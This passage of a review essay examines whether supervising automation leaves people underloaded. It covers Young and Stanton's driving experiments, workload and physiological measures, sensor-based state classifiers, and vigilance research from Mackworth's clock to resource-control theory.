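The finding that cruise control freed no attention was puzzling, because slowing down and keeping a distance take some judgement. Young and Stanton (2004) investigated it in *Taking the load off* with two experiments, each using 12 experienced drivers and the same four levels of automation. In the first, the road was straight, in case steering round bends had hidden the benefit of cruise control. Drivers still gave no more correct answers with cruise control than in manual driving. In the second, the road had bends again and the lead car braked to about 30 mph without warning, 15 times in ten minutes. This time drivers gave more correct answers with cruise control than in manual driving, more still with automatic steering, and the most with both systems together.

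Experienced drivers evidently need little or no attention to keep a constant speed, so automating that task does little to reduce their workload. The same system can therefore reduce demand in heavy traffic but leave it unchanged on an empty motorway. This makes it risky to assume that a driver is underloaded just because some automation is on.

Young and Stanton did not calculate an attention ratio in these two experiments, so they did not test whether capacity shrank. But one result suggests another reason the ratio might fall. When the lead car kept braking, cruise control freed attention, yet drivers did not steer better. Young and Stanton suggested that the drivers might already have been steering as well as they could, or might adjust their performance to keep their workload steady. Drivers who keep their workload steady would also put less effort into the secondary task once automation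 took over. The attention ratio would then fall because they chose to make less effort, not because their capacity shrank.

On the straight road, drivers rated using cruise control as less work than manual driving, although their secondary task scores hardly differed. Across that experiment, the ratings and the scores shared only about 36% of their variation. Because the two measures can change separately, anyone who claims that capacity follows workload has to specify which one it follows.

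Young and Stanton also tested whether skill changes the effect of automation. In *What's skill got to do with it?*, written by 2004 and later included in their book *Driving Automation* (2023), they crossed the four levels of automation with four levels of driver skill, which included learners, ordinary licence holders and drivers with advanced training. Skill made little difference to the workload drivers reported, but it changed how automation affected their secondary task scores. With few exceptions, the eye data again indicated that capacity and workload fell together at every level of skill.

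This makes it less likely that the 2002 result was a fluke of one group of drivers. But the new experiment inferred capacity from eye movements and a secondary task, much as the earlier one did, so it has the same weakness. If drivers work more slowly when they have more time, learners and advanced drivers could both produce a lower ratio even if their capacity had not shrunk.

Young and Clynick (2005) extended the research from driving to flying in a five-page conference paper, *A test flight for malleable attentional resources theory*. Flying is a useful test because the theory concerns attention in general and should apply to pilots as well as drivers. Driving is also unusual in that people can learn to brake almost without thinking, a skill that turned out to affect how they handle an automation failure.

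### Braking when the automation fails

Young and Stanton (2007), in *Back to the future*, finally tested drivers with an automation failure. They compared skilled and unskilled drivers using cruise control either alone or with automatic steering. The car in front slowed down and the automation did not respond, so the driver had to notice, take over and brake. *I thought you were driving!*, another chapter of the 2023 book, presents this study as the culmination of the series because it examines how shrinking capacity affects performance.

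Young and Stanton found an apparently striking increase in reaction times under automation, but they compared their drivers with earlier data from manual driving rather than with a manual group in the same experiment. Reaction times vary with how suddenly the car ahead brakes, how close it is and how much the driver expects it to brake. If the earlier studies differed in any of these, part of the increase may not have been due to automation.

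Even with a perfectly matched manual group, the cause of the delayed braking would be uncertain. A driver with cruise control on expects the car to slow down by itself, so when the vehicle ahead brakes, it is sensible to wait a moment to see whether the system responds. A driver who waits one second will brake a second later than a manual driver, even with no loss of attentional capacity. The driver's foot may also be further from the brake, because the driver has not been using the pedals.

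Some evidence suggests that expectations matter. In a simulator study by Nilsson (1995), which Young and Stanton discuss, drivers approached a stationary queue of traffic, and 80% of the resulting collisions happened with adaptive cruise control on. Yet the drivers rated their overall workload no lower with the system than without it, and Nilsson attributed the collisions to what they expected the system to do. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* also reports a higher risk of collision with the system than in manual driving, both for people who normally used such a system and for those who did not. Among the regular users, the safety margin was strongly related to how they understood the system to work, while their trust in it made no difference.

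Both studies make it harder to treat a late response as a sign of reduced capacity. They do not rule out reduced capacity, since a driver can have both that and the wrong expectations. A better test would measure each driver's attention ratio just before the failure. If capacity matters, the drivers with the lowest ratios should brake latest, even among those who have the same understanding of the system.

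The comparison between skilled and unskilled drivers is more informative, because both groups faced the same failure. Young reports that the skilled drivers responded more effectively and that the less experienced ones were more likely to crash. He attributes this to the automatic habit of braking that drivers develop over years. An automatic response needs little attention, so a loss of capacity should impair it less than a deliberate one. The result fits the theory, but experienced drivers may also notice sooner that they are closing on the car ahead, and they would probably brake better in manual driving too. The result would support the theory only if the advantage of skill were larger after automated driving than after manual driving.

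The protection may also be limited to simple emergencies. Braking for the car in front is the same action every time, and an experienced driver has done it thousands of times. A control-room operator facing an unfamiliar combination of faults has no such habit. Drivers also develop the habit through years of manual driving, which the next generation may not get.

### How fast capacity falls and recovers

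Young and Stanton expected capacity to adjust gradually when demand fell. In *The Decay of Malleable Attentional Resources Theory* (2006), they plotted how it changed over time for drivers in an automation experiment and were surprised to find a significant decline within the first minute.

If this is right, underload does not require a long, monotonous journey. It could affect a driver who switched on the automation for a short stretch of motorway, as well as one who had used it for an hour. It would also mean that shrinking capacity is not the main cause of the vigilance decrement, which develops over many minutes. A supervisor might lose capacity at the start of a watch and become less willing to report signals later.

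But in the first minute a driver also learns that the steering works, gets used to the figures and discovers that nobody is hurrying them. Any of these could lead the driver to settle into a slower pace. A rapid fall makes lost skill or fatigue from a long watch less plausible as explanations. But it is also what we would expect if drivers were choosing how hard to work, because people can change their pace as soon as they notice that they have time.

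Recovery matters more for safety, and less is known about it. In 2021 Young estimated that attention takes tens of seconds, or even about a minute, to recover enough for a person to cope. In 2024 Young wrote that designers of driving systems aim for a recovery time of 10 to 15 seconds, but that full re-engagement can take up to a minute, and that researchers were still investigating it. At 70 mph a car travels between 310 and 470 metres in 10 to 15 seconds, and almost 1.9 kilometres in a minute. Drivers in the 2007 experiment had to react to a car slowing directly ahead, so even a 10-second recovery would have been too slow to help them much.

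Re-engaging in a task also differs from regaining capacity. A driver who takes over needs time to find the pedals, look around, work out what nearby cars are doing and get used to the steering, even if their capacity never shrank. If capacity does recover slowly, this would support task pre-loading, which means giving people more to do before they are likely to need their full attention. If the delay comes from finding out what is happening on the road, better information might help more than extra work.

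### Support from other researchers

Stanton has argued that the effects of automated driving are well established. His editorial *Driving Automation and Autonomy* presents the early experiment in which a third of the drivers crashed as evidence that automation reduces both workload and readiness to intervene, and lists six later studies with the same findings. Stanton was an author of all six. More importantly, finding that automation lowers workload and delays drivers' responses does not show that a smaller attentional capacity causes the delay. Complacency, mistaken expectations and low arousal would all produce the same two findings.

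Some support comes from outside the Southampton group. Young and Stanton cite a study by Bailey and Scerbo of people supervising reliable automation, which they thought supported the theory. They also cite Straussberger and colleagues, who suggested that monotonous air traffic control might shrink capacity. Such work suggests that other researchers find the theory useful, but using it to interpret a result provides weaker support than testing it against the alternatives. Independent confirmation would be strongest if it measured capacity without a self-paced task. Young has suggested that measures of blood flow in the brain might eventually do this.

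In 2021 Young acknowledged the more basic problem that the theory, and perhaps underload in general, may apply only to automation. The theory attributes shrinkage to low demand, and there is no obvious reason why the cause of the low demand should matter. If demand is low enough, a manual driver's capacity should also shrink during a quiet minute on an empty road. Young argues that even easy manual tasks keep people too occupied for this to happen. If so, the theory can still hold, but it applies mostly to people supervising automation. Young and Stanton's "cliff-edge" proposal would remove the need for many of those supervisors by skipping the stages of automation that require them.

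Alternatively, low demand may not be the cause. Automation also takes away the feel of the controls, gives people something to trust besides their own attention, and changes what they expect to happen next. To separate these effects from those of low demand, researchers would have to compare manual and automated tasks that are equally undemanding, then give both groups the same sudden problem. Szalma and Teo's digit-watching experiment approximated the manual half of this comparison. Their students had no automation to rely on and did best when demand was lowest, even though each task lasted 12 minutes, far longer than capacity supposedly takes to shrink. But even the easiest task kept them fairly busy, and no task suddenly became harder.

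## How underload is measured

Besides Young and Stanton's attention ratio, researchers measure what low demand does to a supervisor with questionnaires, simple response tasks, and recordings of the heart, eyes and brain. A supervisor with a low workload score may be underloaded or merely comfortable. To tell which, researchers need to see how well the supervisor responds when something goes wrong.

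### Workload ratings

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* drew on ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments. The finished questionnaire has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), the person's own performance, effort and frustration. In NASA's manual, each scale is a line divided into 20 intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, respondents also choose the one that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they choose it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of the weighted ratings divided by 15.

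A control-room operator might give these made-up answers after a quiet night shift:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Own performance (0 is perfect) | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Effort | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Frustration | 55 | 5 | 275 |

The weighted score is 565 / 15, or about 38. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives 27 here. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveyed 550 studies and found 29 that compared this Raw TLX with the weighted version. Some found the raw version more sensitive, some less sensitive and some equally sensitive. The choice could matter in studies of underload, because a tedious job may score low on every demand but high on frustration.

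Hart notes that a vigilance task that seems undemanding can have an extremely high workload, and attributes this to boredom. An underloaded supervisor might therefore rate the workload low because there is little to do, or high because it is hard to stay alert.

The ratings also don't reliably identify the people who perform badly. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) lists correlations between NASA-TLX scores and performance for several tasks. In three vigilance tasks, with between 101 and 342 participants each, the correlations were −0.31, −0.12 and −0.01, so people with lower scores detected, if anything, more signals. They should have detected fewer if low workload harmed monitoring. Among 173 people in a fatiguing simulated drive, overall workload had almost no correlation with how quickly they responded to a hazard (0.02). These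 comparisons are between people doing the same task, so they don't rule out harm from lowering the demand for everyone. But they do mean an employer could not use the scores to pick out the supervisors most likely to miss something.

Ratings are also relative. Hart warns that a very different task just beforehand can influence them, and that people tailor their use of the scale to the tasks in the experiment, so a score of 20 may not mean the same thing in two studies. People must also sum up a whole session in one set of ratings. Matthews and colleagues point out that brief peaks can have a disproportionate influence, so someone who spent 59 quiet minutes and one frantic minute at a console might mostly rate the frantic minute.

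### Engagement questionnaires

The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire and a shorter version, the Short Stress State Questionnaire, measure how people feel about a task. Both have scales for engagement, distress and worry. People usually fill them in before and after a drive or watch, and researchers calculate a change score for each scale:

change = (mean after − mean before) / standard deviation before

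If a group's average engagement falls from 24 to 18 and the standard deviation beforehand was 4, the change score is −1.5. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare scales with different ranges, but the same six-point fall produces a larger score in a group whose initial scores were similar than in one whose scores varied more.

Engagement is closer to what researchers mean by underload than a workload rating is, but it can fall in any long session. McWilliams and Ward describe an experiment in which engagement fell during manual driving and fell further when drivers used automation. Without the manual group, the researchers could have attributed the whole decline to automation. McWilliams and Ward also warn that answering questions about engagement before a drive may change how engaged people are during it. Self-reported engagement also doesn't measure performance, since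 a driver who reports losing interest may still brake in time.

### Response tasks

Unlike questionnaires given before and after a session, a detection-response task can show when a driver's state changed. Every few seconds, a light, tone or vibration comes on, and the driver presses a button, usually strapped to a finger. Researchers record the response time and the proportion of missed signals, and normally take slow responses to mean that driving has left little spare capacity.

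When demand is low, a slow response could equally mean that the driver has stopped paying attention. McWilliams and Ward describe an hour-long study on real roads in which 22 drivers responded more slowly to vibrations with partial automation than in manual driving, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive. They treat this as a sign of declining vigilance. Slower responses on this task are usually taken to show higher workload, which here would mean that supervising the car was harder work than driving it. The slowing over time fits declining vigilance better, but fatigue from hard work could also cause it.

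A task meant to detect underload may also relieve it, since a driver who must respond to a tone every four seconds has something to do. Less frequent tones would interfere less but would give researchers fewer responses to analyse.

### Heart, eyes and brain

Physiological measures require no extra task. Mental effort tends to raise heart rate and make the intervals between beats more even, so a slow, variable heartbeat suggests low workload. But heart rate also depends on movement, breathing and speech. A driver who stops steering does less physical work, and this alone might slow the heart. Resting heart rates differ between people, so a change from rest is more informative than the raw rate. Even so, Matthews and colleagues cite experiments in which harder tasks made the heartbeat more variable, the opposite of the usual pattern.

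Pupils widen under mental load, but they also respond to light, which changes constantly on a road. They are most sensitive to high load, so they are less useful for telling a light workload from a very light one. Frequent, long blinks and a high percentage of time with the eyes closed are better signs of drowsiness, but a person can be underloaded while wide awake. McWilliams and Ward found that researchers attributed similar blink patterns to passive fatigue in some studies and to mind wandering in others.

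Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Theta waves, at roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second, tend to strengthen over the front of the head when a task loads working memory. Alpha waves, at 8 to 12, tend to strengthen when people pay less attention to the outside world. A common engagement index divides the power of the faster beta waves by the combined power of alpha and theta. A fall in the index is supposed to indicate disengagement, but theta rises with both drowsiness and working memory load, so the index could fall because a person is sleepy or because they are thinking hard.

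Researchers can also measure the brain's response to a particular event. One such response, the P3, occurs about a third of a second after the event and reflects how much attention a person gives it. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017), 20 people drove a simulator for six periods of about five minutes, three of them with automation. They heard a tone every second and pressed a button when it was high-pitched, which was one time in five. With automation, they rated the driving as less demanding and the tones produced a smaller P3. Yet they responded correctly at least 98% of the time in every condition, and no more slowly with automation.

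The smaller P3 is some of the better evidence that automation can reduce attention within minutes, because the drivers reported no more sleepiness with automation than without it. Solís-Marcos and colleagues could not tell whether the drivers' attentional capacity had shrunk, as Young and Stanton propose, or whether they were making less effort. They suggest that the tone task was too easy to reveal any loss of attention. The loss may also have been too small to matter, and only a harder test, such as an automation failure, could show whether it was.

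Blood flow in the brain is another possible measure of underload. Ultrasound can track the speed of blood in the arteries that supply the brain, and near-infrared light can measure oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface. Blood speed and detection rates often fall together during long vigilance tasks. But a person who stops trying might show the same fall in blood speed as one whose capacity has shrunk.

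### A Tesla on two Dutch roads

An experiment at Delft University of Technology shows how much the results of these measures can differ. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, had 16 people drive a Tesla Model S on public motorways, both manually and with Autopilot. Eight owned Teslas and had used Autopilot, and the other eight had never used driving automation. They drove on a busy stretch of the A10 around Amsterdam with many junctions, and on a straight, quiet stretch of the A6, where they usually ended up behind a lorry.

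Each driver spent ten minutes in each of the four conditions and did a detection-response task with tones during the last five minutes. Afterwards the drivers filled in the Raw TLX. Because some data were missing, the averages below come from 15 drivers for the ratings and 14 for the response times.

| Road and drivers | Rating, manual | Rating, Autopilot | Response time, manual | Response time, Autopilot |
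|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy A10, Tesla owners | 48% | 24% | 491 ms | 548 ms |
| Busy A10, new users | 43% | 43% | 460 ms | 532 ms |
| Quiet A6, Tesla owners | 32% | 10% | 386 ms | 379 ms |
| Quiet A6, new users | 30% | 25% | 420 ms | 451 ms |

The owners rated their workload about 23 points lower with Autopilot, while the new users noticed little difference. Yet drivers responded to the tones 38 milliseconds more slowly on average with Autopilot, which suggests that it made driving slightly more demanding. The heart recordings did not resolve this disagreement, because they showed no effect of automation or even of the road, which clearly affected both the ratings and the response times.

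Stapel and colleagues argue against interpreting the slower responses as a sign of underload. Drivers reported no more sleepiness with Autopilot, and their responses did not slow as the minutes passed. The slowing was also greater on the busy road (64 milliseconds) than on the quiet one (13 milliseconds), the reverse of what underload should produce, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Shrinking capacity is also a poor explanation, because capacity would have had to shrink by more than the demand that Autopilot removed. In Young and Stanton's 2002 experiment, drivers did more of the secondary task with automation.

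Stapel and colleagues conclude that attentive monitoring is harder than drivers realise. Skilled drivers steer almost automatically, so automating the steering frees little attention, while checking what the car is doing requires thought. This explanation is plausible for the busy road. On the quiet road, the owners responded about as fast with Autopilot as without it, so there is little sign that monitoring took extra attention there. The owners may also have rated their workload too low, since they came from a Tesla forum and may have been inclined to praise the car.

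The experiment is weaker evidence about everyday supervision. A safety instructor sat beside each driver, the researchers repeatedly told drivers to stay attentive, and each period of automation lasted ten minutes. The tone task also raised the drivers' ratings of mental demand from 32% to 37%. The study therefore shows that conscientious supervision doesn't always produce underload, at least for ten minutes. A driver who feels that Autopilot has halved the work may be less conscientious when alone.

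### Is workload one thing?

Matthews and colleagues argue that measures of workload change together too rarely to support the idea that workload is a single quantity. If it were, a harder task should raise workload ratings, slow responses and shift physiological measures together. In one study they cite, workload ratings and recordings from five physiological sensors were largely independent of one another. In four simulation studies, harder tasks always raised the ratings, but the physiological changes differed between kinds of work.

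Poor measurement could explain some of the disagreement between measures, since sensors pick up movement and people interpret the scales differently. Some studies find that the measures agree, especially when researchers follow the same person over time. Hart thinks the six TLX scales correlate because each measures an aspect of the same underlying thing. But the same person fills in all six at once, so a respondent's general gloominess or cheerfulness could also make them correlate. Matthews and colleagues doubt that even perfect instruments would agree closely, because how hard a task feels, how the body reacts and where people direct their attention are different things.

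Researchers also define workload in different ways. Hart and Staveland define it as the cost to a person of achieving a given level of performance, rather than as a share of capacity. In a busy job, the two usually rise together. But someone struggling to stay awake at a quiet console may have a high workload by Hart and Staveland's definition, even though the task needs little capacity. This may be why people rate monitoring as demanding even when it looks easy.

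Matthews and colleagues suggest two approaches. Researchers could treat each measure only as a predictor, and keep it if it predicts errors or other important outcomes. Or they could work out what each measure reflects, for example by treating workload ratings as a record of how people judge and regulate their own performance. The first approach is more immediately useful for safety, because an employer needs to know who is about to miss an alarm, whatever their state is called.

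### Why there is no lower limit

Engineers want a "redline", a score beyond which workload becomes unsafe. Hart wrote in 2006 that the field was far from having a useful upper redline for the NASA-TLX that applied across tasks, because the ratings are relative. A lower redline is even harder to set, since people can perform well with very little to do.

The Delft results show the difficulty with a lower limit. A limit of 20% would have flagged only the Tesla owners using Autopilot on the quiet road, who rated their workload at 10% but had the fastest average response time in the experiment. Results from other roads vary widely. Stapel and colleagues cite one study in which professional drivers supervising a Tesla rated their workload at 19% on average, and another in which people supervising a prototype rated their workload at 42%, compared with 27% for manual driving. The second group also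 had to change lanes and answer an interviewer's questions, so the scores partly reflect these extra tasks.

Setting a limit for one job is more feasible. A company that runs a control room could collect workload ratings during simulator sessions, introduce failures, and check whether staff miss more of them when their ratings are below some score. The limit might not hold if the displays, the staff or the reliability of the automation changed.

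### Detecting underload as it happens

Several research groups want to replace questionnaires with software trained to recognise a person's state from sensor data. *One size does not fit all* (2025) describes the goal as a system that classifies an operator's state and triggers a countermeasure before performance declines. Unless such a system works on people whose data it has never seen, each new user must first provide examples. The standard test is to train the software on all but one participant, test it on that person, and repeat this for each participant.

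Results from such tests are modest and mostly concern stress and high effort. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) reports an average balanced accuracy of 71% for stress and effort across 21 people, where guessing would give 50%. In *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025), accuracy on new people averaged 71% for stress and exercise, 63% for exam performance and 50% for cognitive load, with wide variation between people. Pilots may be easier to classify, perhaps because flying tasks are more uniform. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft* cites an EEG system that detected workload with 82.6% accuracy across pilots in simulated flight. It also cites a system that distinguished low, normal and high workload with 86% accuracy in ten pilots, but does not describe this as a test on new people.

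Workload models perform worse on new tasks as well as on new people. *REVELIO* (2025) combined eye tracking with other bodily signals to estimate the probability of high load, and found that models trained on one kind of task did worse on others. Its estimates correlated only weakly to moderately with Raw TLX scores, at 0.45 for a game-like memory task and 0.29 for a cooking video game. *FOCUS* (2026) describes generalisation as an important problem for EEG, because the patterns vary with the person, the task and the setting.

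The research closest to underload is on vigilance and fatigue. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, used EEG to distinguish high from low vigilance in air traffic controllers supervising automation, with up to 84% accuracy. They trained the software separately on each controller, labelling the first five minutes of a 15-minute session as high vigilance and the last five as low. They did not check these labels against missed conflicts between aircraft, so the software may have learned to detect time elapsed in the session instead of vigilance. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) took such measurements from the simulator to real trains, where automation leaves drivers with long periods of monotonous monitoring. Fatigue differs from underload, however, which may begin before a person is tired.

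Even a system that detected underload in new people with 71% accuracy would raise many false alarms. Suppose supervisors are underloaded for 10% of a shift, and the system is right 71% of the time whether or not they are underloaded. In 1,000 checks, it would correctly flag 71 of the 100 underloaded moments and wrongly flag 261 of the other 900. Nearly four in five of its warnings would be false, and supervisors might soon learn to ignore them.

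## Vigilance experiments: do monitors fail from too little demand or too much?

Ratings and sensor readings can't settle whether people on a quiet watch have too little to do or too much. Vigilance experiments test this more directly, because researchers can make the watching harder or easier and count the signals people miss. In many of these experiments, people missed more signals when events came faster or were harder to judge. This suggests that monitors are overloaded, but even the easiest of these tasks usually keep people far busier than reliable automation does.

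### Mackworth's clock

In Mackworth's clock test, a pointer moved 0.3 inches every second, and observers had to report double steps of 0.6 inches, according to See (2014), in *Vigilance*. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives 12 double steps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. Either way, no more than about one step in a hundred was a double step.

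Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection* (1993), a chapter by the psychologist Joel Warm. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline usually ended within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. A half-hour break restored performance completely. Noyes, in a short history of the field, adds that feedback also helped, as did amphetamine in the short term. In another experiment, observers watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply after an hour, when a message encouraged them to try harder. Mackworth also told observers to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, but this made no difference.

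The break could have worked by relieving monotony or by letting tired observers recover. The benefit of amphetamine suggests that low arousal was part of the problem, though a stimulant might also help people keep up a tiring effort. The effect of the telephone message is harder to explain by exhaustion, because the observers improved without a rest, unless the call itself was enough of one. Before the call, they could apparently have paid more attention to the clock than they did.

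### Opposite predictions

According to the older underload theories, monitors fail because their arousal falls. In the 1990s, Robertson, Manly and colleagues instead proposed mindlessness, in which observers stay awake but slip into a thoughtless routine and stop trying to pay attention. If either explanation is right, a harder or livelier task should help people detect signals.

Resource depletion theory, the main overload theory, predicts the opposite. If watching uses up attentional resources faster than people can replenish them, they should miss more signals on a harder task, and their performance should decline sooner. The theory concerns particular resources for controlling thought and action. Helton and Russell (2015) distinguish it from the idea that people run out of general willpower, so evidence against that idea isn't automatically evidence against resource depletion.

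Experiments that change the pace of events favour the depletion explanation. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people are slower and less accurate when events come faster, and their performance usually declines more over the watch. This happens even when researchers keep the proportion of signals the same. People also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, which leave them no predictable moments to rest.

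Making the task more complex has had less consistent effects. Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once and found that their performance deteriorated from the first signal. But Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch and found little or no decline over several hours, although the observers missed many signals throughout. Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demand improved performance only up to a fairly low level and then worsened it.

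One reason for the conflict may be that tasks can be demanding in different ways. Showing identical dots at a faster rate leaves less time to judge each one but doesn't make the task more interesting. A more varied task may hold people's attention better even though it is harder. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which fainter signals made the decline worse, while signals that varied more in appearance improved performance. Speeding up a dull task can therefore show whether overload harms monitoring, but it is a poor test of whether more interesting work would help.

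### Is watching mindless?

Robertson and colleagues designed a task to encourage mindlessness. People press a key for every ordinary event and hold back when a rare signal appears. After hundreds of presses the action should become automatic, so they should press the key for signals too. Robertson's group found that people who scored as absent-minded on a questionnaire did worse on this task than others. But Grubb and colleagues had found in 1994 that absent-minded people did as well as others on an ordinary vigilance task and rated it as more demanding. They may have been compensating with extra effort, which would mean they weren't doing the task mindlessly.

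In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) compared the two kinds of task. They had 64 students play the role of quality inspectors in an electronics factory for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, a part appeared for a fifth of a second as a large dot between two small ones. One part in 20 was faulty, with a small dot 1.5 cm from the large one instead of 1 cm. Half the students pressed a key for faulty parts, and the other half pressed it for good parts. If pressing for good parts made people mindless, those students should have found the work easier and less stressful than the others did.

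Students in both groups rated their workload almost identically, near the upper end of the NASA-TLX, and much higher than other students rated four minutes of sorting cards by suit. They also ended the watch more distressed and less engaged than the Dundee questionnaire's norms. Their scores for thoughts about the task and their own performance rose from 0.20 standard deviations below the norm to 0.56 above it, so they had at least not stopped caring how well they did. Detection fell during the watch in both groups, and it fell less among the students who pressed for good parts, although their version of the task was supposed to make them more mindless.

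However, the ratings do not show what students were doing when they missed a signal. A student who kept drifting off and refocusing would probably find the watch exhausting and worry about missing signals. The card sorters also worked for four minutes instead of 50, and almost any repetitive task may feel worse when it lasts that much longer.

The scoring could also have hidden some lapses. If a student who was supposed to press for good parts stopped pressing, every faulty part that appeared counted as detected and every good part counted as a false alarm. This group's false alarm rate was 15.8%, compared with 3.0% in the other group. Grier and colleagues attribute the difference to a conflict between pressing the key and holding back. If lapses caused some of the difference, the smaller fall in detection is misleading.

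In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed a wider range of evidence, including workload ratings, measures of brain activity and studies of stress. They rejected the traditional view that watchkeeping takes little effort. People become less engaged and more distressed during a watch, more so when the task is harder. This makes it hard to argue that watchkeepers typically fail because they are relaxed.

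People can find a dull task hard without running out of mental resources. Some physiological results also fit underload better than overload. Pattyn, Van Cutsem and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging Exercise Science, Cognitive Psychology, and Medical Practice*, cite experiments in which people's bodies relaxed as their performance fell, and others in which the largest declines in performance occurred with lower brain activation.

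### Hazards in the fog

Watching dots and dials is very different from supervising a machine, so Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested people in a simulated automated car. Participants watched the road for hazards for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, and had trouble staying engaged. The vigilance decrement can therefore occur in simulated automated driving, but the experiment could not show whether overload or underload caused it.

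The same researchers tried to find out in 2019 by varying the demands of monitoring. Sixty licensed drivers, with an average age of about 20, took part for course credit. The simulated car kept itself in lane at 60 mph on a straight, foggy road. Other cars waited at junctions, and about 5% of them stuck out 38 cm into the driver's lane. The automation supposedly could not detect these, so the driver had to press a button on the steering wheel to report them.

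Half the drivers passed a waiting car every two seconds, and half passed one every four. Within each half, some knew that the cars would alternate between left and right, while the others could not predict the side. Over the whole drive, drivers at the faster pace judged 1,200 cars, 64 of them dangerous, and those at the slower pace judged 600, 32 of them dangerous.

Drivers detected a larger proportion of the dangerous cars at the slower pace, and when they knew which side to watch. Pace had the greater effect. Detection also fell over time, mainly between the first and second ten minutes. The researchers concluded that overload probably caused the decline. They suggested rest breaks, systems that adapt when drivers are overloaded, and limiting automation to conditions where monitoring demands are manageable.

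The experiment is good evidence that drivers miss more hazards when they must judge more cars, but weaker evidence about why they get worse with time. If monitoring uses up resources, the drivers with the hardest task should have deteriorated fastest. Their detection rate did fall the most, by 20% compared with 6% for those with the easiest task, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 15 drivers in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. Workload ratings were high in every group but did not differ between groups. The researchers suggest that drivers may not notice when monitoring becomes more demanding.

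The researchers also found a small loss of sensitivity during the drive, which depletion theorists have long treated as a sign that resources are running out. The drivers became less willing to respond too, possibly because the practice drive, in which 10% of cars were dangerous, had led them to expect more hazards than they then met. The researchers argued that such expectations could not explain the loss of sensitivity.

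But sensitivity is hard to measure when people make few false alarms. Fraulini (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, responds to an argument by Thomson, Besner and Smilek that this biases the usual measures. If an observer who makes no false alarms becomes more cautious, only their hits can fall, so they may appear less sensitive even though they can tell signals from non-signals as well as before. In the 2019 experiment, about 11% of the false alarm scores were zero, and the researchers had to replace them with a small positive number before calculating sensitivity.

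A second problem is that lapses of attention can look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose a driver normally reports 90% of dangerous cars and 5% of safe ones, but daydreams for a quarter of the drive and reports nothing during that time. Hits fall to 67.5% and false alarms to 3.75%. Sensitivity (d') appears to fall from 2.93 to 2.23, and the criterion (c) rises from 0.18 to 0.66, although the driver judges cars as well as ever when paying attention. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, identifies such lapses as a third possible cause of missed signals, one that is difficult to distinguish from lower sensitivity combined with a stricter criterion. The drivers in the fog made fewer hits and fewer false alarms as time passed, as they would if they sometimes stopped paying attention, so their loss of sensitivity doesn't rule out mindlessness.

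Researchers have disagreed since at least 1963 about whether sensitivity falls during a watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed changes during a watch to a stricter criterion, while Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in sensitivity. According to *The vigilance decrement*, some early researchers thought that stricter criteria explain most misses when events are slow, and that lower sensitivity matters more when events are fast. If they were right, a loss of sensitivity in a fast task may not occur in supervisors who have little to judge.

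Even the slower pace in the fog was fast compared with real supervision. A new car appeared every four seconds, and drivers could see it for only 325 milliseconds. The San Antonio driver had a clear view of the stationary Honda for about 12 seconds, roughly 37 times as long. A dangerous car appeared every 75 seconds on average, whereas See notes that sentries often stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything significant. The researchers may have compared a very busy task with a fairly busy one and never tested workloads low enough to cause underload.

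A third group of drivers who passed a car every two minutes would have been closer to real supervision. But each driver would have met only 20 cars in 40 minutes, with one dangerous car on average, so the researchers would have needed many more drivers to measure detection reliably. Another approach is to keep the monitoring task the same and add a secondary task, as Mishler and Chen did. The 2019 researchers recommended comparing automated with manual driving, because earlier work by Matthews and Desmond suggested that underload may be the greater concern in manual driving.

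### Attention that goes elsewhere

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) proposed an explanation for both sets of findings in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*. In their theory, a person's total attentional resources stay constant during a watch. The mind tends to wander by default, and people need executive control, the ability to direct their own thoughts, to stay focused on the task. As time passes, they exert less control, and more of their resources go to thoughts about other things.

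Suppose an observer has 100 units of attention and gives 90 to the task at first, but only 50 after half an hour. Performance will then suffer on a task that needs 70 units, but not on one that needs 40. Harder tasks can therefore show larger declines even though the observer still has all 100 units. Livelier tasks can also help if they make it easier to stay focused. The theory also fits the effect of Mackworth's telephone message, since an observer whose attention has wandered can refocus without a rest.

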